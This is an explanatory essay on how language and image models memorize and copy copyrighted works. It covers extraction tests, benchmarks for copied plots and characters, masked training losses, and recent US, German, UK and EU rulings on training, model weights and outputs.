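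Cooper helped develop the competing measures, so he has a stake here, but the argument about controls doesn't depend on who makes it. He also accepts that the longest matches in the paper, up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. His critique shows that the coverage figures are unsupported, but it doesn't establish how much of each book the models had memorized.

The 50-token minimum is a rule about evidence, and it shouldn't decide how much copying the law allows. A match as short as the extracts in *Infopaq* may well come from the novel, but the match alone usually can't prove it. Enough short matches together could prove it if the evaluator knew how many to expect from books the model wasn't trained on.

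### What an evaluator should report

A complete claim about extraction gives the title, the length of the match, the sampling budget, the share of the work and a baseline. The results for *The Da Vinci Code* include all five. Given 50 tokens from the book, Llama 3.1 70B has a 95% chance of reproducing the next 50 exactly within 100,000 attempts, for passages that cover 12.3% of the text. In a later novel by the same author, excluding older quotations, no 50-token passage had a probability above $10^{-21}$ of being reproduced. The budget matters because a different one could raise the share to 68.5%. The length and baseline are needed to rule out matches that are only five-word phrases any model would write.

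The choice of works matters most when testing a claim that a model doesn't reproduce its training text. An average over mostly obscure books can hide failures on famous ones, as in the Apertus tests, so the evaluator should report bestsellers separately and test them with short and long prompts that start at several points in the text. If the model was trained with the goldfish loss, the evaluator should also include works that exist in several layouts. The evaluator should choose the titles before running any tests, because someone who chose afterwards from the 200 books in the 2025 study could find enough examples to argue that Llama 3.1 70B memorizes whole novels, or that it memorizes almost nothing.

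## Testing for copying that is not word for word

Suppose a model writes that a lighthouse keeper let his clock run down after his brother drowned and told an inspector the date in gallons of lamp oil. An extraction test would give this passage a score near zero, although a court could well treat it as a copy of Aldo's story. A model that recited the first chapter of *The Great Gatsby* would score high on the same test, but it would not infringe copyright in the United States, where the novel's copyright expired at the end of 2020.

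*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, a February 2026 position paper, argues from cases of both kinds that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Four of its five authors, including Elkin-Koren, also wrote the critique of privacy-based definitions.

### Thick and thin protection

Whether a reworded copy infringes depends on how much original expression is left in the work after a court filters out everything that is free to copy. If little is left, lawyers call the protection thin, and only a near-identical copy infringes. Ordinary product photographs and news articles that mostly report facts have thin protection. If a lot is left, as in a novel with well-developed characters, the protection is thick, and someone can infringe by retelling the work in new words. A reworded summary might therefore infringe the copyright in a novel but is unlikely to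 infringe the copyright in a news article.

Extraction tests suit works with thin protection because they detect the only kind of copying that infringes such works. But researchers who write about copyright mostly run these tests on novels, where the tests can miss a lot of infringing copying that is not word for word.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* gives several examples of memorization that probably doesn't infringe. Researchers have extracted telephone numbers from language models, and pictures of a generic mannequin used to display T-shirts from image generators. The tests on *Apertus* produced similar false positives. Some recipe lists, tables and contents pages got high ROUGE-L scores because the model had learned the template, which leaves few choices about what comes next.

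The paper's main example of what it calls a copyright breach without memorization is Nintendo's Mario. Image generators draw him in new poses and scenes, and the paper prints several of these pictures that, as far as its authors know, were not in any training data. The description is accurate only if "memorization" means storing one particular picture. A model that draws Mario's cap and moustache when the prompt mentions neither has learned them in training. The example is better evidence that tests for copies of single images miss copied characters.

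The paper recommends that evaluators ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether a model without access to the work would produce something similar.

### The case for counting exact words

The best argument for testing verbatim extraction is that it is still the clearest evidence of copying available. Lemley and Cooper treat it as evidence that the weights encode the work, and they consider near-verbatim outputs similar enough to infringe. A long match rules out independent creation, and if the text is protected, it also nearly proves substantial similarity. An evaluator can measure such matches without deciding what a novel's ideas are, and can estimate the false alarm rate from text the model was not trained on. It is much harder to estimate how often two novelists would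 independently invent the same plot.

Courts have also found exact words easier to deal with. Lemley and Cooper cite a Munich decision from November 2025, which held that ChatGPT infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics. In 2024, a California court in the United States dismissed a claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books infringed. In 2025, a New York court let authors pursue the narrower claim that some outputs were substantially similar to their works.

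Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different results. If a model recites a protected novel, that is strong evidence against its developer, whereas a failure to recite anything is weak evidence in the developer's favour, at least for fiction. Developers who use a masked loss want to rely on this weaker evidence.

### Plots and characters in stories

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) built what they believe was the first test of non-literal copying by language models. They chose 118 novels still in copyright with plot summaries in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. GPT-4 listed about twenty important events from each summary, and the researchers also collected the characters' names. They gave each model the opening of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story.

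A smaller language model checked each story for every event on the list. Chen and colleagues counted a story as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it used more than three names that weren't in the prompt. They tested literal copying separately, on 16 books. The model being tested received 200 words and had to produce the next 50, and a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counted as copying. The table shows how often each model copied.

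| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, copied phrases blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These models are old now, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The literal column also comes from different books and prompts than the others, so 10.5% and 6.9% don't show that literal copying was more common. Comparisons within a column are more reliable. In the "blocked" row, a program rejected any token that would complete a phrase from the protected books. This removed nearly all the literal copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events or characters.

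Instruction tuning reduced all three kinds of copying, so a developer can make a model copy plots less often. But Meta hasn't published the data it used, and the model also got worse at answering questions about the books. Its score fell from 40 to 30 out of 100. A version of Llama 2 13B that other researchers tuned on public data copied events five times as often as the original, although its rate of literal copying was still 0.1%.

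Human annotators agreed with 68% of the events the checker reported, and the checker found 87% of the events the annotators found. The checker was much more reliable on names. Chen and colleagues didn't include novels the models had never seen, which would have shown how many events match by chance. The 0.2% for Llama 2 7B suggests that false alarms are rare, but a more fluent model could fit more events into a story and so match more by accident.

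The scores also can't serve as a legal test. Copyright doesn't protect names on their own, so four shared names show that the model drew on the book, but they don't establish infringement. Six shared events could be central to a novel's plot or common to most school stories. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from the results.

### Characters in images and video

Copyright in a character covers pictures that its owner never drew. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a model drawing Mario dancing. The picture would still infringe, but a test that searches the training data for a matching image won't detect it.

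In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to generate 50 popular characters, including Batman, Pikachu and Elsa, with five image generators and one video generator. They used GPT-4V, a model that can read images, to judge whether each output was recognizable as the character. Its judgments were 82.5% accurate.

The main tests used an image generator called Playground v2.5. Prompts that included a character's name produced about 60% of the characters, and descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name produced about 48%. Five keywords did almost as well if they often appeared beside the character's name in a large public set of image captions. The prompt "videogame, plumber" produced Mario.

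The results from short prompts are more serious. A 60-word description of Mario can include his red cap and blue overalls, and then the user has supplied much of the expression. The prompt "Videogame, plumber" contains only an idea, so the model must have supplied the expression. Testing with such prompts is close to the experiment that Cohen's definition of tainted training suggests.

He and colleagues also tried to stop the models from generating recognizable characters. When a language model rewrote the prompts to be more generic, the number of recognizable characters fell from about 30 to 14. It fell to about 4 when they also told the generator to avoid the character's name and associated keywords. For the video generator, the two methods together reduced the number from 28 to 11. Both methods are applied only during generation, so anyone who has the model's weights can leave them out.

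A newer benchmark, *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026), contains 500 videos, but it tests detection software rather than what a generator has learned. The generator produced 250 of the videos when given a picture of something copyrighted, and the other 250 from text alone. The benchmark labels the text-only videos free of copyrighted content. That label is doubtful because He and colleagues got copyrighted characters out of a video generator using only text.

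### A language model as judge

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, score more aspects of a text. Their system, PSALM, uses GPT-5-nano to compare two passages on writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building, scoring each from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). Four more scores estimate whether EU law might excuse the similarity, for instance as parody or because the shared elements are stock.

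They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 passages from Dutch literature published before 1900, translated into English or modern Dutch. Then they used an unlearning method to make it forget roughly 130 of the passages. For those passages in English, the average score for the four content measures was 0.21 before fine-tuning and 0.99 after it. But the fine-tuned model was reciting the passages word for word, and a verbatim copy has the same plot and characters as the original, so the high scores aren't evidence of non-literal copying.

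After unlearning, exact matches disappeared, and average scores for content and style fell to between about 0.15 and 0.35. Some outputs were still "very similar" or "near-identical" to the original in their characters or world-building. Scharrenberg and Sun read this as a lasting trace of the training texts. But some of the remaining similarity could have come from the prompts, because those given to the unlearned model mentioned characters, settings or events from the passage, whereas those given to the original model contained only abstract themes.

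Scharrenberg and Sun tested GPT-5-nano on 50 pairs of texts they had written to represent each level of similarity, and it usually gave the expected score. No lawyers scored the pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

### Models trained with a masked loss

Nobody appears to have published a test for copied plots or characters in a model trained with a masked loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* compares goldfish and standard models by ROUGE-L. *Democratizing AI* (2025) counts only exact matches, in models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights that were trained further with half the tokens masked. The closest thing to a test of content is a BERTScore comparison by Hans and colleagues, in which goldfish models stayed much closer in meaning to the training texts than a control did.

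*ParaPO* trains a model to prefer paraphrases of text it has memorized. Llama 3.1 8B could largely continue 15.6% of book excerpts before this training and 1.6% after it. However, the training had only a limited effect on non-literal copying, as measured by CopyBench. A masked loss acts before the model has memorized anything, but it may have the same limitation because it also targets particular sequences of tokens.

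For fiction, a masked loss's two goals, keeping the facts in a text and preventing copying, also conflict. Chen and colleagues count correct answers about a novel as useful knowledge, but the "facts" of a novel are its author's inventions. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit held for this reason that a book of trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed. In CopyBench, the models that knew most about the books also tended to copy more from them. If a masked model answers questions about a novel as well as a standard model does, it probably knows enough to retell the plot.

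A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Wei and colleagues planted one of two sentences with the same meaning in training data and found that models preferred the planted wording after as few as four copies. To test for plot instead of wording, a researcher could write pairs of short stories with different plots and plant one story from each pair, chosen at random, in the training data of a masked model. The researcher would then retell both plots in new words and check which retelling the model assigns a higher probability. A consistent preference for the planted plots would show that the model had learned them despite the mask.

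The table gives one output for each combination of wording and legal result, leaving fair use aside.

| | Probably infringes | Doesn't infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | A chapter of *Harry Potter*. A mask can prevent this. | The first chapter of *The Great Gatsby*, in the United States. A mask can prevent this too. |
| In new words | A story that follows *Harry Potter* event by event with the same characters. The effect of a mask is untested and probably small. | A fresh account of the facts in a news article. A mask has little effect unless the article is the only source. |

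A hashed mask treats both outputs in the top row alike, and so does ParaPO. With ParaPO, the model could largely recite the opening words of only 1.5% of public-domain books and poems, down from 26.5%. A developer can avoid much of this loss by masking only sources still in copyright, but that doesn't help with the retold *Harry Potter*, because the model can learn the plot from reviews and study guides.

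### Style

Copyright usually does not protect style. Anyone may paint in the Cubist style, and in 2020 a federal court in Michigan rejected a claim to own the anime style. AI companies' defenders often use this to argue that a model that imitates an artist copies only style.

Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, argues that this slogan misstates the law. His main example is the illustrator Hollie Mengert. In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and shared the model. Its pictures had new compositions but looked like her work. Sobel defines style as a combination of expressive choices, and argues that copyright can protect the combination even if it protects none of the choices separately. This resembles the rule in *Feist* that copyright can protect an original selection of facts.

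Judges find such combinations hard to assess because they have to take a picture apart to remove whatever is free to copy, but also judge its overall look, which disappears when they take it apart. Sobel argues that generative models are built to find and reproduce exactly this kind of similarity. He is writing mainly about visual art, and a novelist's style may be easier to separate from a particular novel.

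In *Copyrighting Style*, Buccafusco finds that federal courts are about evenly split on whether copyright protects style. He thinks both sides are right, because style is partly idea and partly expression. He proposes that a later work should infringe only if it copies both the earlier author's manner and the subject the author applied it to. Under this test, a painter who learns another artist's way of painting sunsets and uses it to paint his hometown in Oregon, which she never painted, doesn't infringe. The same is true if he asks a model to make the picture.

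On this view, a high PSALM score for writing style would matter only if the scores for plot or character were high too. A story about a baker in the dry style of the lighthouse story would be lawful. A training objective that followed Buccafusco's rule would have to let the model learn a book's style and subject, since each is free to use separately, and stop it only from combining them again.

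## What a changed objective alters in law

A developer who trains a language model on a novel may copy it at three points. The developer copies it to build the training set, the finished weights may hold enough of it to count as another copy, and the model may output parts of it to users. The copyright owner can sue over any of these, and a defence to one claim often doesn't apply to the others.

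### Copies made in order to train

A developer that uses a masked loss still copies the whole book to train on it. In the United States, it needs either a licence or the fair use defence for that copying. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on that defence two days apart in June 2025, and both considered memorization.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" because the models learned from the books in order to write something different, as a well-read person might. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5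 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over that library.

The authors argued that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed that they had, and that the weights therefore held near-complete copies. The defence still succeeded, because the authors never claimed that a user had received infringing text, and Anthropic used software to block such text from reaching users. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would make "a different case". A masked loss would have added little to what the filter already did.

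Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, but on much narrower grounds. Experts using prompts designed to extract training text got no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's Llama models, so he saw little risk that Llama would replace the books by reciting them. Later tests by Cooper and colleagues support his view for Richard Kadrey's own novel, but suggest that J. K. Rowling would have had much better evidence that Llama could recite her work.

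Chhabria worried more about what he called market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce endless new ones, which may compete with the originals without copying their sentences. He thought this would make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases, but the thirteen authors offered almost no evidence of it, so they lost. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books.

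In Cooper's terms, this is a dispute about market substitution, which he separates from both memorization and extraction. He defines substitution as a copy close and complete enough for someone to use instead of buying the original, and warns that results about memorization don't automatically show substitution. Dilution is broader, because the competing book need not be a copy. A mask can stop a model from replacing a novel by reciting it, but when the mask works as intended, the model can still write a hundred other novels for the same readers.

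#### Learning what copyright leaves free

The legal theory that best fits masking comes from *Fair Learning* (2021), in which Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that copying a work to learn its unprotected content should generally be fair use, even if the learner copies all of it. For example, the makers of a self-driving car need photographs to teach it what a stop sign looks like, and they don't care about the photographer's choice of lighting. Lemley and Casey found the question harder when the developer wants the expression itself, as when someone trains a system on a pop star's songs to write another in her style.

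Oren Bracha, another law professor, goes further in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*. He argues that copies made only to extract unprotected information don't use a work's expression in the sense that matters for copyright. On his view they don't infringe, so the developer doesn't need a defence.

A developer could offer a masked loss as evidence that it wanted a book's facts and not its wording. The mask is good evidence that the developer didn't want the model to recite the book, but much weaker evidence that it didn't want the model to learn from how the author wrote it. The loss still rewards the model for predicting the author's exact next token at every unmasked position, which is three tokens in four with the mask that Hans and colleagues mostly used and 49 in 50 in Apertus.

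Critics of the theory say language models can't learn from text in any other way. Meta told Chhabria that it wanted the statistics of the books, such as word order, word choice and syntax. He answered that these are how people express their ideas. The U.S. Copyright Office took the same position in its 2025 report, which describes models as absorbing how writers select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, since fair use wouldn't let a student copy every book in a library to get an education.

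This criticism is right that developers want well-written books because of the writing, which counts against the claim that training ignores expression. It leaves open how much of anyone's expression the model retains. A habit of arranging words that ten thousand novelists share belongs to none of them, so a model that has kept only such habits has kept no particular author's expression. A masked loss reduces the amount of expression retained. Whether that matters depends on whether a court is considering the use of expression in training or its retention in the model, and in deciding fair use, courts consider mainly the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

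The Office thought that, under the factor on the amount taken, training on whole works would weigh less heavily against a developer who effectively limits the model's output of protected material. A mask is one such limit. Alsup likewise looked at how much text reached the public. But winning this factor may not be enough. Ross won it in the district court and still lost the case, even though its product showed users only uncopyrighted court opinions.

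The next major American decision on training may come from New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In early November 2026, the judge had yet to rule on fair use in the publishers' claims, which cover 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Several briefs supporting OpenAI argue against the idea of market dilution. The federal government has told the court that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers reply that the companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

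The value of a mask in these cases depends largely on whether the judge accepts Chhabria's theory of market dilution. If he does, proof that a model can't recite an article addresses only a small part of the publishers' case, but if he counts only copies that could replace the original, it could be among a developer's best evidence.

#### Text and data mining in Europe

European law has no general fair use defence, but it has an exception that resembles Lemley and Casey's theory. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

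*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) is the most important recent guidance on whether the mining exception covers language models. Maciej Szpunar is an advocate general, a member of the EU's Court of Justice who advises the judges before they rule. His opinion of 3 November 2026 concerns *Like Company v. Google*, the court's first case on generative AI. He concludes that training reproduces works, but that the mining exception generally permits it. He also concludes that such training doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the works, which is hard to reconcile with Chhabria's view.

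*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the two conditions Szpunar attaches. The developer must have lawful access, which rules out using pirate libraries or breaking through technical barriers. The developer must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, such as the file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. A mask does not help meet either condition. A developer who trains on a pirated novel fails the first condition even with the best mask available.

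The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who may not rule on training at all. Szpunar advised the court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his answers were provisional.

Moving the training abroad may not avoid these disputes either. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, in Munich. According to Conventus Law, the court relied on a venue rule for collecting societies to hear a claim about training in the United States, then applied American copyright law and rejected the fair use defense. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around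 its download restrictions.

### The weights as a copy

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a novel, publishing the weights distributes copies of the novel, and everyone who downloads them makes another. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted this reasoning for models that have retained substantial protected expression, and noted that it could apply to people who had no part in the training. American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, so the copyright owner of one memorized book could in principle ask a court to have an entire model destroyed.

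Courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers to this question a week apart in November 2025. In the Munich case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple requests. The judges found the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. They held that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction, separate from the one in the output. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that neither reproduction fell within the German text and data mining exception.

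Under this reasoning, masking is more useful to a developer than it was in *Bartz*. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment leaves the mining exception available for training that doesn't lead to memorization. A developer whose mask worked could rely on the exception for the whole process, from collecting the text to releasing the weights. A filter on the output wouldn't achieve this, because the lyrics would still be in the weights.

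The same Munich judges applied the rule to music in *GEMA v. Suno*. According to The Freelance, they compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. The comparison works well for lyrics that the model produces whenever someone asks for them, but less well for a passage it produces once in a billion attempts, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time.

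Several lawyers think the Munich court's reasoning was wrong from the start. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court mislabels memorization as reproduction and misunderstands machine learning. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the judges treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough, even without a physical copy inside the model. If "physical copy" means a readable one, this second objection would also imply that an MP3 file isn't a copy, since nobody can read a song in its bytes. But Wyczik has identified a real gap. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the court's theory as covering a model that can regenerate protected content on request, which is a much stricter test than the mere possibility of reconstruction. The nine songs met both tests, so the difference didn't affect the outcome, but it could decide a case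 about a masked model.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that such a copy could be intangible, but rejected the claim because the model didn't store Getty's pictures and never had. In her view, a model doesn't become an infringing copy just because its developer exposed it to copyrighted works during training.

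The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced nine songs when prompted, while Getty had no comparable evidence about its photographs. A judge could consistently hold that a model's weights are a copy of a work the model can reproduce, but not of a work that was only used to train it. In *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, Osler nonetheless expects an international consensus to take years. Getty asked the Court of Appeal to reverse the decision in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A broad win for Getty would hurt developers who use masks as much as any others, since it could make a model an infringing copy because of how it was trained, regardless of what it retained.

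#### How easily the work comes out

American courts have rejected claims that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. According to Lemley and Cooper, courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a fixed form from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. A DVD plainly fits this definition, but Congress did not write it with an object in mind that might produce the work on one attempt and something else on the next.

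Lemley and Cooper forecast that courts will take a functional approach, and find a copy of a particular work in a model only if extracting that work is straightforward. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The forecast doesn't especially favor his former clients, since by Cooper's measurements the functional approach would make Llama 3.1 70B a copy of *Harry Potter*.

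Under this test, the training objective matters a great deal because it largely determines how hard extraction is. But applying the test requires putting a number on "straightforward". Suppose a model gives each unmasked token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99.9%. With no mask, it reproduces the passage on 95% of attempts. If a mask hides a quarter of the tokens and the model has an even chance of guessing each one, it succeeds on about one attempt in 6,000. Someone would need about 18,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage.

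Generating 18,000 attempts, or about 900,000 tokens, costs at most a few dollars with a small open model, so an owner could call the extraction easy on cost alone. The developer has a better argument, which is that only someone who already had the book could pick out the one correct version among thousands of wrong ones, so the model would be useless for reading it. A court that took the statutory word "perceive" seriously should find that persuasive, but a court that followed the reading of *GEMA* that worries Wyczik might not.

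Masking would fail first on lyrics like those in *GEMA*. Lyrics are short, and many websites print them with different line breaks and different ways of marking a repeated chorus. Each layout can get its own mask, as happened with Keats and Shakespeare in Apertus. Even if every copy were identical, a mask as light as the one in Apertus would leave more than a third of all 50-token stretches untouched, and 50 tokens is enough for most of a chorus. To protect against a claim like GEMA's, a developer would need to mask lyrics more heavily or leave them out of the training data.

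### What users receive

Most American suits still concern training, but a growing number concern what models produce. A developer whose model reproduces fewer works faces fewer of these claims, and American rules on damages show roughly how much that is worth. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can seek statutory damages instead of proving a loss. These are usually $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, however many times the defendant copied the work.

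The number of works a model can recite therefore matters more than how often it recites them. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in ten million contains a long passage from a protected novel, which makes 100 infringing answers a day. A mask that makes recitation a hundred times rarer reduces this to one a day, but if the model still recites the same 50 bestsellers over a year, their owners can claim as many awards as before. If the mask instead cuts the number of recited novels from 1,000 to 50, the largest possible total of those awards falls from $150 million to $7.5 million.

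The *Bartz* settlement was 200 times that second figure, and it concerned copies on Anthropic's computers that no user saw. A claim over the training set can cover every book in it, while a claim over outputs is limited to the books that appear in them.

Reducing recitation also does not address outputs that copy a story in new words. In October 2025, Sidney Stein, the New York judge handling the cases against OpenAI, refused to dismiss authors' claims over such outputs. ChatGPT had summarized George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and outlined an alternative sequel to one of his books, and it could do both without reproducing any of Martin's sentences. Stein thought a reasonable jury could find these outputs substantially similar to the originals, though he left fair use for later.

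#### Articles that the chatbot looks up

*Like Company v. Google* shows a different limit. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, is suing over answers that Google's Gemini chatbot produced using articles it fetched from the web. The claim rests on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers, but Advocate General Szpunar's reasoning still closely follows the line between ideas and expression. In his opinion (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), he considers the facts in a news article free for anyone to use. In his view, an answer can infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall.

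Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that an answer can infringe even if it paraphrases. Like Company's own example probably still fails the test for infringement. Its article reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics' objections, none of which were in the article.

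A masked loss would not help Google in a case like this. The article is in the prompt when the model answers, so the model can copy it without having memorized it. Masking preserves this ability, because the model still learns to use masked text as context. To limit copying from retrieved articles, a developer has to instruct the model differently, compare its answer with the source, or train it to state facts in its own way.

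Szpunar would hold a provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. A developer could argue that a mask is such a measure for text the model learned in training. To show that the mask works, the developer would need separate test results for bestsellers.

#### The EU code of practice

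The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signing the code doesn't establish that a company complies with copyright law.

Most of the copyright chapter concerns the training data. Whatever loss they train with, signatories promise to write and follow a copyright policy, crawl only content they can lawfully access, stay away from known piracy sites, respect opt-outs, and give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

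One promise does concern what models produce. Signatories must use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and must forbid infringing uses in their terms. This applies whether a company runs the model in its own product or supplies it to someone else. A customer who receives the weights can remove a filter but can't easily undo a mask, so masking suits the commitment unusually well. However, the code doesn't name a method or limit the safeguard to exact words, so a signatory that relied on a mask alone would still have to explain what it does about plots and characters.

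| Act | Effect of a masked loss | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Copying works to train | None on the copying itself. It may help a fair use defence by limiting what reaches the public, but not against claims of market dilution, pirated sources or ignored opt-outs. | US: *Bartz* and *Kadrey* (fair use on their facts), *Ross* (not fair use), New York ruling pending. EU: the mining exception, with Szpunar's non-binding opinion. |
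| Holding works in the weights | Potentially decisive if the mask makes extraction hard. Weak for lyrics and for famous texts that circulate in many layouts. | Germany: *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *GEMA v. Suno* (a copy). UK: *Getty* (not a copy, under appeal). US: no ruling, only Lemley and Cooper's forecast. |
| Giving text to users | Fewer verbatim passages. Untested on plots and characters, and no effect on articles that the chatbot retrieves. | US: substantial similarity, with Stein's 2025 decision letting the authors' claims proceed. EU: *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Szpunar's opinion and the code of practice. |
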